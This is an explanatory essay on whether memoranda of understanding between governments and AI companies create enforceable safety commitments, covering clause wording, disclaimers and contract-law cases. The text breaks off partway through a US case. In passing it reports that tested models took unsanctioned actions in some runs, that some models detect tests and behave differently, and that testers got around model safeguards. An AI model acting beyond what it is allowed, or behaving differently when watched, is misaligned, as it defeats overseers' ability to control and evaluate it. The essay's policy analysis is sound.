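# Can Memoranda of Understanding Between States and AI Companies Secure Enforceable Safety Commitments?

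## What is a memorandum of understanding, and what does it mean to enforce one?

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed document in which two parties record what they intend to do together, usually worded so that it is not a contract. Universities sign them before joint projects, and government ministries sign them with their foreign counterparts. Since 2024, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore have signed MOUs or similar agreements with artificial intelligence (AI) companies. These cover testing new AI models, sharing information about risks, and often investment. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed with the American company that makes the Claude models, ends with a clause describing it as "voluntary, not legally binding".

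MOUs are a form of soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct without being legally binding. Diplomats have the most settled conventions for them. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, published by the foreign ministry (DFAT), treats an MOU between governments as a political commitment that creates no legal rights or duties. Officials are to write "will" where a treaty would have "shall", and "come into effect" instead of "enter into force". DFAT's model text lets either government leave on six months' notice and rules out taking any dispute to a tribunal. British practice is similar. A member of the House of Lords read out the Foreign Office's guidance in a debate republished in Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022). Under that guidance, a treaty differs from an MOU in that its parties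 intend to create legal obligations, and "there is no hybrid". Drafters of MOUs are also to avoid the word "agreement", though the speaker pointed out that a minister had used it when describing the government's arrangement with Rwanda to the House.

Those rules apply between governments. When the other party is a company, ordinary contract law applies and the document's title matters much less. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guide for its own staff, warns that the name has no specific meaning in English law. A document with the basic elements of a contract, including offer, acceptance and an intention to create legal relations, is a contract whatever it is called. Cambridge's template makes the first three clauses non-binding and the rest binding. The Foreign Office rules out this mix between states, but it is routine between institutions, so one has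 to read the clauses to know which commitments are binding.

### Why governments and companies sign them

The obvious attraction of a memorandum for a government is speed. Australia announced in December 2025 that it would seek arrangements with leading AI companies. In the second week of March 2026, a senior official emailed Anthropic to ask for a meeting on how the text should treat the government's expectations of data centres, according to papers that officials later released under freedom-of-information law (Australian Government, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei*, 2026). The minister signed the memorandum on 1 April. Few parliaments could pass a statute on the same subjects in that time.

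An MOU also needs no vote. Under a 2010 Act, the UK government must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely. The UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that ministers need not tell Parliament that an MOU with another state exists. In a March 2026 Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), a speaker complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that the government often chooses the form. This complaint applies only partly to MOUs with AI companies, because a minister can usually sign an ordinary contract with a company without a vote too. An MOU with a company does let the government avoid legislation, which is the only route that would bind the company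 without its agreement.

An MOU also leaves room to change course. The first American memoranda with AI companies date from August 2024, under President Biden. By May 2026, officials had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The Australian brief describes the MOU as working like a "head agreement", with more detailed deals "possibly negotiated" afterwards. The company can also drop an MOU, just as ministers can when priorities change.

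Companies have their own reasons to sign. Australian officials recorded that Anthropic wanted to discuss its chief executive's views on AI and "opportunities for investment in Australia". In the memorandum (Australian Government, 2026), the company ties its respect for Australian laws and values to keeping a "strong social licence for investment", that is, public acceptance of its business. Companies can also benefit from government testing. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which announced the 2024 memoranda, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, feedback on possible safety improvements. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that government testers can draw on national security information that private firms mostly lack.

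Signing may also help a company delay regulation. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (Sandle). A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to keep the voluntary system credible.

### From press statement to regulation

An MOU is one of several instruments a government might use, which can be ordered roughly from weakest to strongest in legal force.

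| Instrument | Whose agreement it needs | What the state can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement or public pledge | The company's | Complain in public |
| MOU | Both parties' | Complain, or stop cooperating |
| Contract | Both parties' | Sue, or go to arbitration |
| Contract ratified by statute | Both parties' and the parliament's | Sue, on terms that can override other laws |
| Regulation | The lawmaker's; the company's is unnecessary | Fine, order or prosecute |

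The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten principles for responsible AI development, sit at the bottom of the scale. Their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The White House accord of 29 September 2026 sits slightly higher. It is a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). By early December the six had set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The deadline made the accord more specific, but precision does not by itself give a commitment legal force.

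The contract ratified by statute is less familiar. A government negotiates a deal with one company, and parliament then passes an Act approving it. Western Australia has long governed large iron-ore mines this way.

Institutions that use MOUs tend to regard them as second best. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's template, *Memorandum of Understanding on Project Funding* (2016), includes an instruction to use it only where a more formal contract is impossible. Cambridge likewise tells its staff to use a contract once money or intellectual property is involved. This advice is hard to apply to the AI memoranda, which touch on large risks but involve little money. A company that can satisfy a government with a statement of intent also has no strong reason to offer more.

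### Binding, enforceable, kept

People who ask whether an MOU "has teeth" are usually asking three questions at once. A text is *legally binding* if it creates a duty that the law recognises, whether or not anyone enforces it. A promise is *enforceable* if someone other than the promisor can make the promisor worse off for breaking it, and *legally enforceable* if that other party is a court, an arbitrator or a regulator. A promise is *kept* if the promisor does what it promised, for whatever reason.

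A promise can be legally binding, carry a penalty for breach, or be kept, each without the other two. If a builder gives a false name, takes a deposit under a written contract and vanishes, the contract binds him, but nobody can make him pay for breaking it. If a teenager promises to be home by eleven, no court would enforce the promise, but her parents can take away the car keys if she breaks it. A traveller who promises to post a book to a stranger he met on a train may well do so, even though no law obliges him and the stranger could never find him if he forgot.

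The words "not legally binding" in a memorandum mean only that it creates no legal obligations. A government may still be able to impose consequences on a company for a breach, and the words are not evidence that the company will breach it.

Outsiders can find it hard to check whether an AI company has kept to a memorandum, because they depend on what the government discloses. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether government testers had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's answer that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests. In July, however, he told Parliament that testers had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing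 Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Why testing an unreleased model takes consent

Much of what governments want from these companies concerns *frontier models*, AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests such a model before release for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Testers might check whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether a user can get around its refusals with prompts.

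The government bodies that do this work are called *safety institutes*, whatever their official titles. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, set up in 2023. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical specialists and a budget of £66 million a year. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

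Good tests require a lot of help from the developer. Under the American agreements, companies may hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), because testers cannot tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out. eWeek reports that in July 2026 the British institute also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, gave the models internet access, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Even with full cooperation, the results must be interpreted carefully. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

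An unreleased AI model is a set of files on computers that the company owns or rents. Once the model is on sale, a government can at least buy access like any other customer. Before then, officials have no general right to see it unless a statute gives them one, so they have to ask the company for access.

Permission to test a model also does not give the government power to stop its release. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that its own institute judged a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan referred to sector-specific laws and to procurement rules that can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, but named no power to hold a model back. In June, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*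 (2026), a peer claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not respond to the rest of the claim. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a proposal by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

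The European Union does have a statute, the AI Act. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and a company that refuses faces fines. But the Act's definition of such a model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The power may therefore not cover the unreleased models that companies voluntarily share with the British and American institutes.

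Relying on a company's consent is also risky because a third party can pressure the company to withhold it. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had dropped the request by October 2026. In the meantime, Britain had no legal claim to the models.

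### Four ways to make a promise stick

A court could hold a company to a promise it has come to regret. It can award damages or order performance if it finds a contract, or if some other legal doctrine gives effect to the promise without one. A separate law that applies to the promise could also hold the company to it. For instance, a statute against misleading the public might cover a company that advertises a safety commitment and ignores it, even if the memorandum itself has no legal force.

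Self-interest may also be enough to make a company comply. The company may value its reputation or the test results, or fear the regulation that could follow a scandal, and scholars of soft law have built theories of compliance on such motives. These are reasons to keep a promise, but they count as enforcement only when customers, investors or officials can take something away from a company that breaks it.

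Lastly, a state may control things the company needs, such as export permission, public contracts, land or electricity. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the US government issued a directive against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5. A speaker in the Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' notice before it had to cut off everyone except US citizens. The government relied on export controls, a power it had whether or not Anthropic had signed a memorandum.

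## What do the signed documents commit AI companies to?

Britain has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Australia has published one with Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acts for the British government in all four of its memoranda. Each of the five takes about five minutes to read, and each mentions safety. Because the clauses are so short, it helps to ask what a company would have to do to break them.

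### The safety clauses

The oldest of the five is the memorandum that the UK government and Anthropic signed in February 2025. In its only sentence on safety, the two sides state that they "will continue their research collaboration" through the AI Security Institute to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and will work together to reduce those risks. Anthropic could break this commitment by ending all work with the institute, but it would be hard to break it by only doing less. For example, if Anthropic had been sharing four models a year and cut that to one, it would still be collaborating.

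Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI similarly "will collaborate" with the government to understand and reduce risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply, provided it collaborated in some other way. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser. Cohere, a Canadian developer, will work with the government on the science and standards of AI security, which "may include exploring research collaborations" with the institute. Cohere could probably breach this only by refusing to talk to officials.

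Google DeepMind made the most concrete promise. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". Refusing access would break that promise. But the text doesn't define "priority" or specify whether access comes before release, how long the testers get, or whether the company removes safeguards for them. Google DeepMind could therefore wait until launch day to provide a model and still plausibly claim to have complied.

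Much of this cooperation had begun before the parties signed. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Anthropic promised to "continue" a collaboration, and OpenAI's clause mentions an "existing partnership". If these companies keep sharing models, the memoranda therefore can't take much of the credit. Isaac and Larter also announce a second memorandum, between Google DeepMind and the institute itself, on longer-term research. The two plan to share models and data, publish joint reports, and study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

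Clause 2.1, the main safety clause in the Australian Government memorandum, begins "Technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions". It has no verb of its own and depends on an earlier line in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts". In clause 2.2, Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with local research institutions, including on AI safety.

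Anthropic described its commitments in firmer terms than the memorandum uses. It announced that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The memorandum does not mention joint evaluations, and "technical exchanges" could mean much less than sharing findings. Clause 2.1 also names Australia's AI Safety Institute as a partner, but nearly eight weeks after the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

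Everything known about Anthropic's October 2026 memorandum with Singapore comes from the company and the press. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports a pledge to hold technical exchanges with the government to evaluate the company's models. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the exchanges will cover testing standards and incident response. Anthropic's head of policy for the region told reporters that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, so Singapore seems to have obtained less than Britain did from Google DeepMind. Under Singapore's June 2026 memorandum with Microsoft, the two sides will develop tests together but only explore ways to get access to frontier models, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

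| Memorandum | Subject of the safety clause | Verb | Deadline | Means of checking | Consequence of breach | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government and Anthropic, February 2025 | Research with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and risks | "will continue" | None | None | None | None |
| DSIT and Cohere, June 2025 | Science and standards of AI security | "will work together"; details "may include exploring" | None | None | None | None |
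| DSIT and OpenAI, July 2025 | Understanding and reducing risks | "will collaborate"; details "may include" | None | None | None | None |
| DSIT and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Information exchange, joint research, access to models | "will deepen"; "providing" | None | None | None | Ends after 36 months; no terms for leaving early |
| Australian Government and Anthropic, April 2026, clause 2.1 | Technical exchanges with safety institutes | None of its own; "intend to cooperate" | None | None | None | None |
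| The same, clause 2.2 | Safety research with Australian institutions | "will also explore" | None | None | None | None |
| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026, as Koh reports it | Technical exchanges on evaluating models | "pledged" (Koh's word) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The missing deadlines, verification methods and exit terms matter more than the choice of verbs. If a commitment has a firm verb but no deadline, a company can put off the work indefinitely without being in breach. Without an agreed way to check compliance, the two sides could disagree about whether a breach had happened. The lack of exit terms is less of a problem for a company that wants to leave, since a party to a non-binding text can just stop complying. Notice would still help the other side. The six months in DFAT's model text would give a safety institute time to finish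 its tests or find the information elsewhere.

The five published texts also lack the promises that would matter most if a test went badly. No company agrees in them to delay a model, fix a particular fault that the testers find, or report an accident. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts come closest, with a joint intention to "mitigate" risks, but they do not specify each party's responsibilities.

### The disclaimers

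The Australian Government text is "a statement of intent and is not intended to have legal effect". The British memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding" and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so they do not affect any contract the parties have made elsewhere. The Google DeepMind version extends this to future agreements. A binding contract on confidentiality or the handling of model files, for example, could therefore coexist with a memorandum. The memoranda do not show whether any of these companies has such a contract with the British institute.

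DSIT and Google DeepMind wrote the longest set of general terms, which resembles a contract in some ways. It gives both parties' postal addresses, names Google LLC, the American company, as the company signing, and uses the word "shall", which British and Australian officials normally keep for binding texts. "Shall" occurs twice, both times about data. Shared data "shall be handled in compliance with all applicable data privacy laws", which only repeats an existing legal requirement. The parties also need a separate agreement before they process any personal data.

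Other disclaimers concern public money. Australia's memorandum gives Anthropic no "preferential treatment" in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and taking part in Britain's will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in future competitions for contracts. These terms protect rival bidders, and procurement law might well have required them anyway. Through them, both governments have declined in writing to use the memoranda to reward a company with public contracts.

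### Investment, data centres and public services

Most of the text in these documents is about subjects other than safety. In the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, one of the seven bullet points on joint work concerns safety. The others cover online public services, science, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use AI. Safety takes up two of seven in the OpenAI text, three of ten in Cohere's and one of three sections in Google DeepMind's. In the Australian document, it takes up two of nine clauses, and half of the second is about Anthropic's plans to expand there. Counting clauses is a crude measure, since one strong clause could outweigh ten weak ones, but the stronger clauses in these documents tend to be the commercial and scientific ones.

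British scientists "will receive priority access" to four Google DeepMind research tools, which DSIT and the company list by name. Cohere "will provide fellows with access" to its latest models under two government fellowship schemes. In Australia, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data centres. An official could check any of these commitments within a few months. Companies may be more specific here because they give up little, since scientists who get free access to a tool may later become customers. The safety commitments may also look less specific because the details are sensitive and sit in unpublished documents, such as Google DeepMind's separate memorandum with the institute.

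The publicity around the signings shows the link to investment even more plainly. When Britain announced the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) also said that a technology pact with the United States had helped bring in more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. When Anthropic signed its Australian memorandum, it gave four research institutions A$3 million in credits for using its models. Singapore's May 2026 memorandum with OpenAI came with more than S$300 million from the company. According to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from Singapore's digital ministry, the memorandum's aims are applied innovation, training and wider access to AI. The ministry's agreement with Google the same month is similar, though MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) mentions "a secure ecosystem" among its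 goals.

### What Australian officials wanted from the signing

The Australian Government's brief for ministers meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 1 April 2026 lists three aims under the heading "What we want": to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia "in line with our national interest", to recognise the signature of the memorandum, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. The list does not name safety, but further down the brief includes "investment, safety and research" as areas in which the government wants to "turn intent into action". The brief's summary of the memorandum also puts advanced AI and safety first.

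A second brief, for the department's most senior official, describes the memorandum as setting out the government's expectations of how Anthropic's investments should benefit Australia's AI industry. That description is fair to the text, but odd for a document that Anthropic presented as centred on safety. The briefs are limited evidence of the government's aims, however, because ministers usually want political points for a meeting with a chief executive. The officials who released the papers also withheld several passages, including those on sensitivities, and some of the government's safety aims may be in the withheld text.

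The emails show that some of the drafting effort went into the data-centre expectations. On 11 March, three weeks before the signing, the acting head of the technology division asked for a suggested edit to the memorandum on these expectations, ready to send to Anthropic the next morning. Colleagues marked the follow-up messages as urgent. The published clause on data centres is also the firmest in the document. On 24 March an official proposed themes for a separate meeting with Anthropic on safety, and the released papers include an undated agenda for a one-hour technical meeting on AI safety. The agenda set aside fifteen minutes for testing and monitoring and another fifteen for relations with government, including "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety". The memorandum has no clause on such a protocol, although one could be very useful to a government.

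A second batch of papers, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that on 13 March, the day after a meeting with Anthropic, a senior official circulated an updated memorandum together with a "Confidentiality Deed". A deed is a formal document that binds the person who signs it even if they get nothing in return. The officials evidently thought that secrecy might need a binding document. The readable pages contain no signed copy of this deed and no draft of a deed for safety. The memorandum also does not require either side to negotiate the more detailed safety arrangements envisaged in the ministers' brief.

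### The American testing agreements

The American agreements have a narrower purpose than the British and Australian memoranda. As NIST announced them, they cover testing and joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, with no chapters on public services or data centres. Under the memoranda of August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a "framework" for the US AI Safety Institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". This wording is clearer about timing than anything in the published British texts. Google DeepMind could keep its promise to Britain by giving access on launch day, but that seems not to be enough under the American agreements.

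A "framework" for access may not guarantee access. The announcement could mean that the company must submit every major model, or only that it must follow a set procedure when it chooses to submit one. It also doesn't define "major". If the company can decide which models are major, it could withhold a model that might cause it problems.

According to NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, testers from across the government may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback through a group of officials called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about, for instance, how a foreign military attacks computer networks. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

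The same announcement ties the renegotiation of the 2024 memoranda to the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which terms had changed. The word "safety", used throughout the 2024 announcement, does not appear in the 2026 one, which is about national security, AI security and "the state of international AI competition". The change in wording is partly branding, since the institute had also dropped "safety" from its own name. It might also reflect a narrower set of tests. An office that tests for national security might reasonably leave it to someone else to test for safety problems such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice.

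NIST does not appear to have published the full text of any of the five companies' agreements, original or renegotiated. The public knows from the announcements who signed, roughly what the testing is for, and that access can come before release. The announcements do not cover how many days the testers get, whether a company may refuse a particular test, who may see the results, or how either side can leave. Outsiders also cannot compare the 2024 and 2026 versions to see whether OpenAI and Anthropic now promise more or less. Australia put its memorandum online the day it was signed, so the public can read its terms, though they seem vaguer than those of the American agreements.

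### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of states and companies signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, with a note that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

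Even the wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between versions. In the Dutch and Élysée versions, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification", most likely because someone in Ottawa posted an earlier draft. Verification is also missing from the memoranda.

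The companies' promises in Paris are broader than those in any of the memoranda, and a few are firmer. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. None of the published memoranda contains a similar promise. The shutdown promise has no qualifier, and an inspector could in principle test it by asking for a demonstration.

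The commitment to outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thought its current practices were good enough could sign this and change nothing. On incidents, the signatories declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". All of them promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. How much this adds depends on the country, because where a government has no such standards, there is nothing yet to comply with.

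The states also made promises, which is rare in these documents. They will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Publication would help outsiders a good deal if it happened, but none of these commitments has a deadline.

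Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The United States had concluded its own accord with six companies in September.

The Paris Call also differs from the British and Australian memoranda in that it uses the word "commit" freely and does not say that it is not legally binding. The Dutch government files it under "Diplomatic statement".

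## Could a court enforce one of these memoranda?

Suppose Anthropic stops all technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, without notice or explanation. The Australian government has already spent A$2 million on secure computers for testing the company's models, and it sues. The memorandum specifies no court or governing law, so an Australian court would probably hear the case and apply Australian contract law, which still draws on English decisions.

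To prove that a memorandum is a contract, the government would have to show that both sides intended to be legally bound, that the terms are certain enough for a judge to apply, and that the people who signed had authority to bind their side. It would also have to show *consideration*, meaning that each side gave or promised something in exchange for what it got. If it failed on any of these, it could still try to rely on another legal doctrine.

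### Did the parties intend a contract?

The best-known case on this question is Rose & Frank v Crompton. JR Crompton, an English manufacturer, sold its carbon paper in the United States through a single distributor, Rose & Frank. In 1913 they signed a document pledging their honour to carry out the arrangement and agreeing that no court would have jurisdiction over it. Crompton later refused to fill some orders, and the distributor sued. The trial judge disregarded the honour clause because he thought it contradicted the rest of the document and offended public policy. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Justice Atkin saw nothing absurd in business people choosing to rely on honour or self-interest instead of law. In 1924 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that the document was not a contract.

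That greatly weakens the Australian government's claim, because its memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", a phrase that is shorter than Crompton's clause but just as clear. The government has also described such memoranda on its website as "non-legally-binding arrangements", and Tim Ayres, the minister who signed this one, announced that it "outlines options for future collaboration". Anthropic (2026) announced the memorandum in firmer terms, which can't override the signed text but might matter under laws against misleading the public.

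Rose & Frank won part of its case because the Lords held that each order Crompton had accepted was an ordinary contract of sale, even though the arrangement behind the orders was not legally binding. An AI memorandum could likewise lead to enforceable contracts. Australia and Anthropic left themselves free to make "separate arrangements" on particular subjects. If they signed a contract for the testing of one named model, the government could sue on it.

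Without a disclaimer, the parties' intentions are harder to judge. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a bank had lent money to a tin-trading company whose parent refused to guarantee the loan but gave the bank a "comfort letter" stating that its policy was to make sure the subsidiary could pay its debts. The subsidiary failed when the tin market collapsed in 1985. The trial judge ordered the parent to pay, but the Court of Appeal held that the letter only described the parent's policy at the time. The parent had accepted "a moral responsibility only". Anthropic makes similar statements in the Australian memorandum, such as that it "is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values". An English judge could read this as a description of the company's attitude when it signed.

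An Australian judge soon took the opposite view of a similar letter, in Banque Brussels Lambert v Australian National Industries. Justice Rogers thought it absurd that companies would bargain hard over a statement, lend millions relying on it, and then treat it as having no legal force. But he made an exception for parties who expressly choose to rely on honour alone. Without the disclaimer in the Australian memorandum, some Australian judges might therefore be willing to find enforceable promises in it.

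The British memoranda would probably be no more enforceable. The word "shall" in the Google DeepMind memorandum is weak evidence that it is binding, because judges read a document as a whole and this one also contains the words "voluntary, not legally binding". The Paris Call has no such disclaimer, but a judge would probably see it as a diplomatic declaration with many signatories, and would want strong evidence that any of them expected it to be enforceable in court.

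### Are the terms certain enough?

In *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992), the House of Lords considered an agreement to negotiate. Mr and Mrs Miles had agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing business to the Walford brothers for £2 million, and to stop dealing with other buyers. They then sold it to someone else for the same price. The brothers thought the business was worth £3 million and sued for the difference. They argued that the couple had promised to keep negotiating in good faith for as long as they wanted to sell.

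The Lords rejected the claim. Lord Ackner asked how a seller under such a duty would know when he could walk away, and how a court could decide whether his reasons were good enough. Each side in a negotiation is entitled to pursue its own interests, including by threatening to leave. He concluded that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content". In his view, however, a court could enforce a promise to use "best endeavours", or a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period.

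Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, argue that the reasoning in *Walford* is faulty and that later decisions on mediation undermine it. Tompkinson and Bueno (2009), in *Enforcing agreements*, describe several Court of Appeal decisions that distinguished *Walford* and enforced duties to negotiate in good faith. But the clauses they discuss were in commercial contracts, and a plaintiff suing on an AI memorandum would first have to show that a contract existed.

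Anthropic and the Australian government have promised each other "technical exchanges and collaborations", without saying how many, how often or about which models. A judge would therefore have no basis for deciding whether one meeting a year was enough. This may matter less in the imagined case, because no exchanges at all is too few on any reading. A judge would find it harder to decide whether Anthropic was free to stop. If the contract was otherwise binding but had no notice period, a judge might require reasonable notice.

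Australian officials described the memorandum as working like a "head agreement", with more detailed deals possibly to follow. The leading Australian case on such agreements is *Masters v Cameron* (1954). Cameron had agreed to sell her farm to the Masters family, "subject to the preparation of a formal contract of sale" that her solicitors would accept. The family paid a deposit and then pulled out. The High Court of Australia held that people who plan to sign a formal contract later may already be bound if they have settled all the terms and either only want a fuller document or have only put off performing some of the terms until they sign. But they may instead intend not to be bound until they sign. The court thought Cameron and the Masters family had intended this, so the family got its deposit back.

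The AI memorandum is weaker than Cameron's document, which at least settled the price, the property and the date. Australia and Anthropic also agreed that the memorandum does not "commit either party to future arrangements". Their later conduct could still matter. Astris Law's *Masters v Cameron when negotiations become binding* describes a recent Australian decision, under appeal in June 2026, and warns that people who mark a deal "subject to contract" but act as though it were final may be bound by it. If Anthropic and the institute followed a fixed testing schedule for years, a lawyer could argue that they had made a contract by conduct, but the signed disclaimer would make that argument hard to win.

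American courts have sometimes been more willing to enforce a promise to negotiate. In 1982 the Tribune Company accepted a letter from a pension insurer offering to lend it $76 million for 14 years at 15.25% interest. The letter called the deal a "binding agreement" but left many terms open. Interest rates then fell sharply, and Tribune refused to go on negotiating unless the lender accepted a new condition. In *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (1987), a federal district court in New York held that Tribune had bound itself to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith, though the loan could still have fallen through if the two sides had honestly failed to agree.

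This reasoning could help a US agency if its unpublished agreement with, say, OpenAI contained similar language. OpenAI might then have a duty to negotiate the terms of a test in good faith, which is much less than a duty to hand over a model. But the judge in Tribune's case also recognised a "strong presumption" against finding a binding obligation where terms are still open and the parties expect to sign further documents. He thought a company could easily protect itself by not accepting words like "firm commitment". Ropes & Gray's *Important decision regarding enforceability of bank commitment papers* (2010) reports that New York's highest court later rejected the federal courts' classification of preliminary agreements. Federal contract law would apply to an agreement with a US agency, so the New York decisions would only be a guide.

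### What did each side give, and who could sign?

Consideration can be quite small. In the Walfords' case, a letter from their bank confirming that it would finance the purchase was enough. Two promises can also be consideration for each other. But the Australian government promised Anthropic very little. It offered no advantage in procurement, grants or regulation, and it only "intends" to take part in the technical exchanges. If the judge decides that these statements of intent are not promises, they can't be consideration either.

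The American agreements may more easily meet the requirement of consideration. Exchanging access to a model for the testers' feedback looks like an ordinary bargain, provided both sides promised it. Governments can also avoid the need for consideration by using a deed, like the one Australian officials circulated on confidentiality.

The Australian government would have no difficulty establishing the signatories' authority in the imagined case, because a minister signed for the Commonwealth of Australia and Anthropic's chief executive signed for the company. Authority matters more when a company tries to hold a government to a promise. The classic American example is the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In 1945, farmers in Idaho told the local agents of a government-owned insurer that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown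 with winter wheat. The agents said the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted the farmers' application. Drought then destroyed most of the wheat. A published regulation excluded reseeded land from coverage, but neither the farmers nor, apparently, the agents knew about it.

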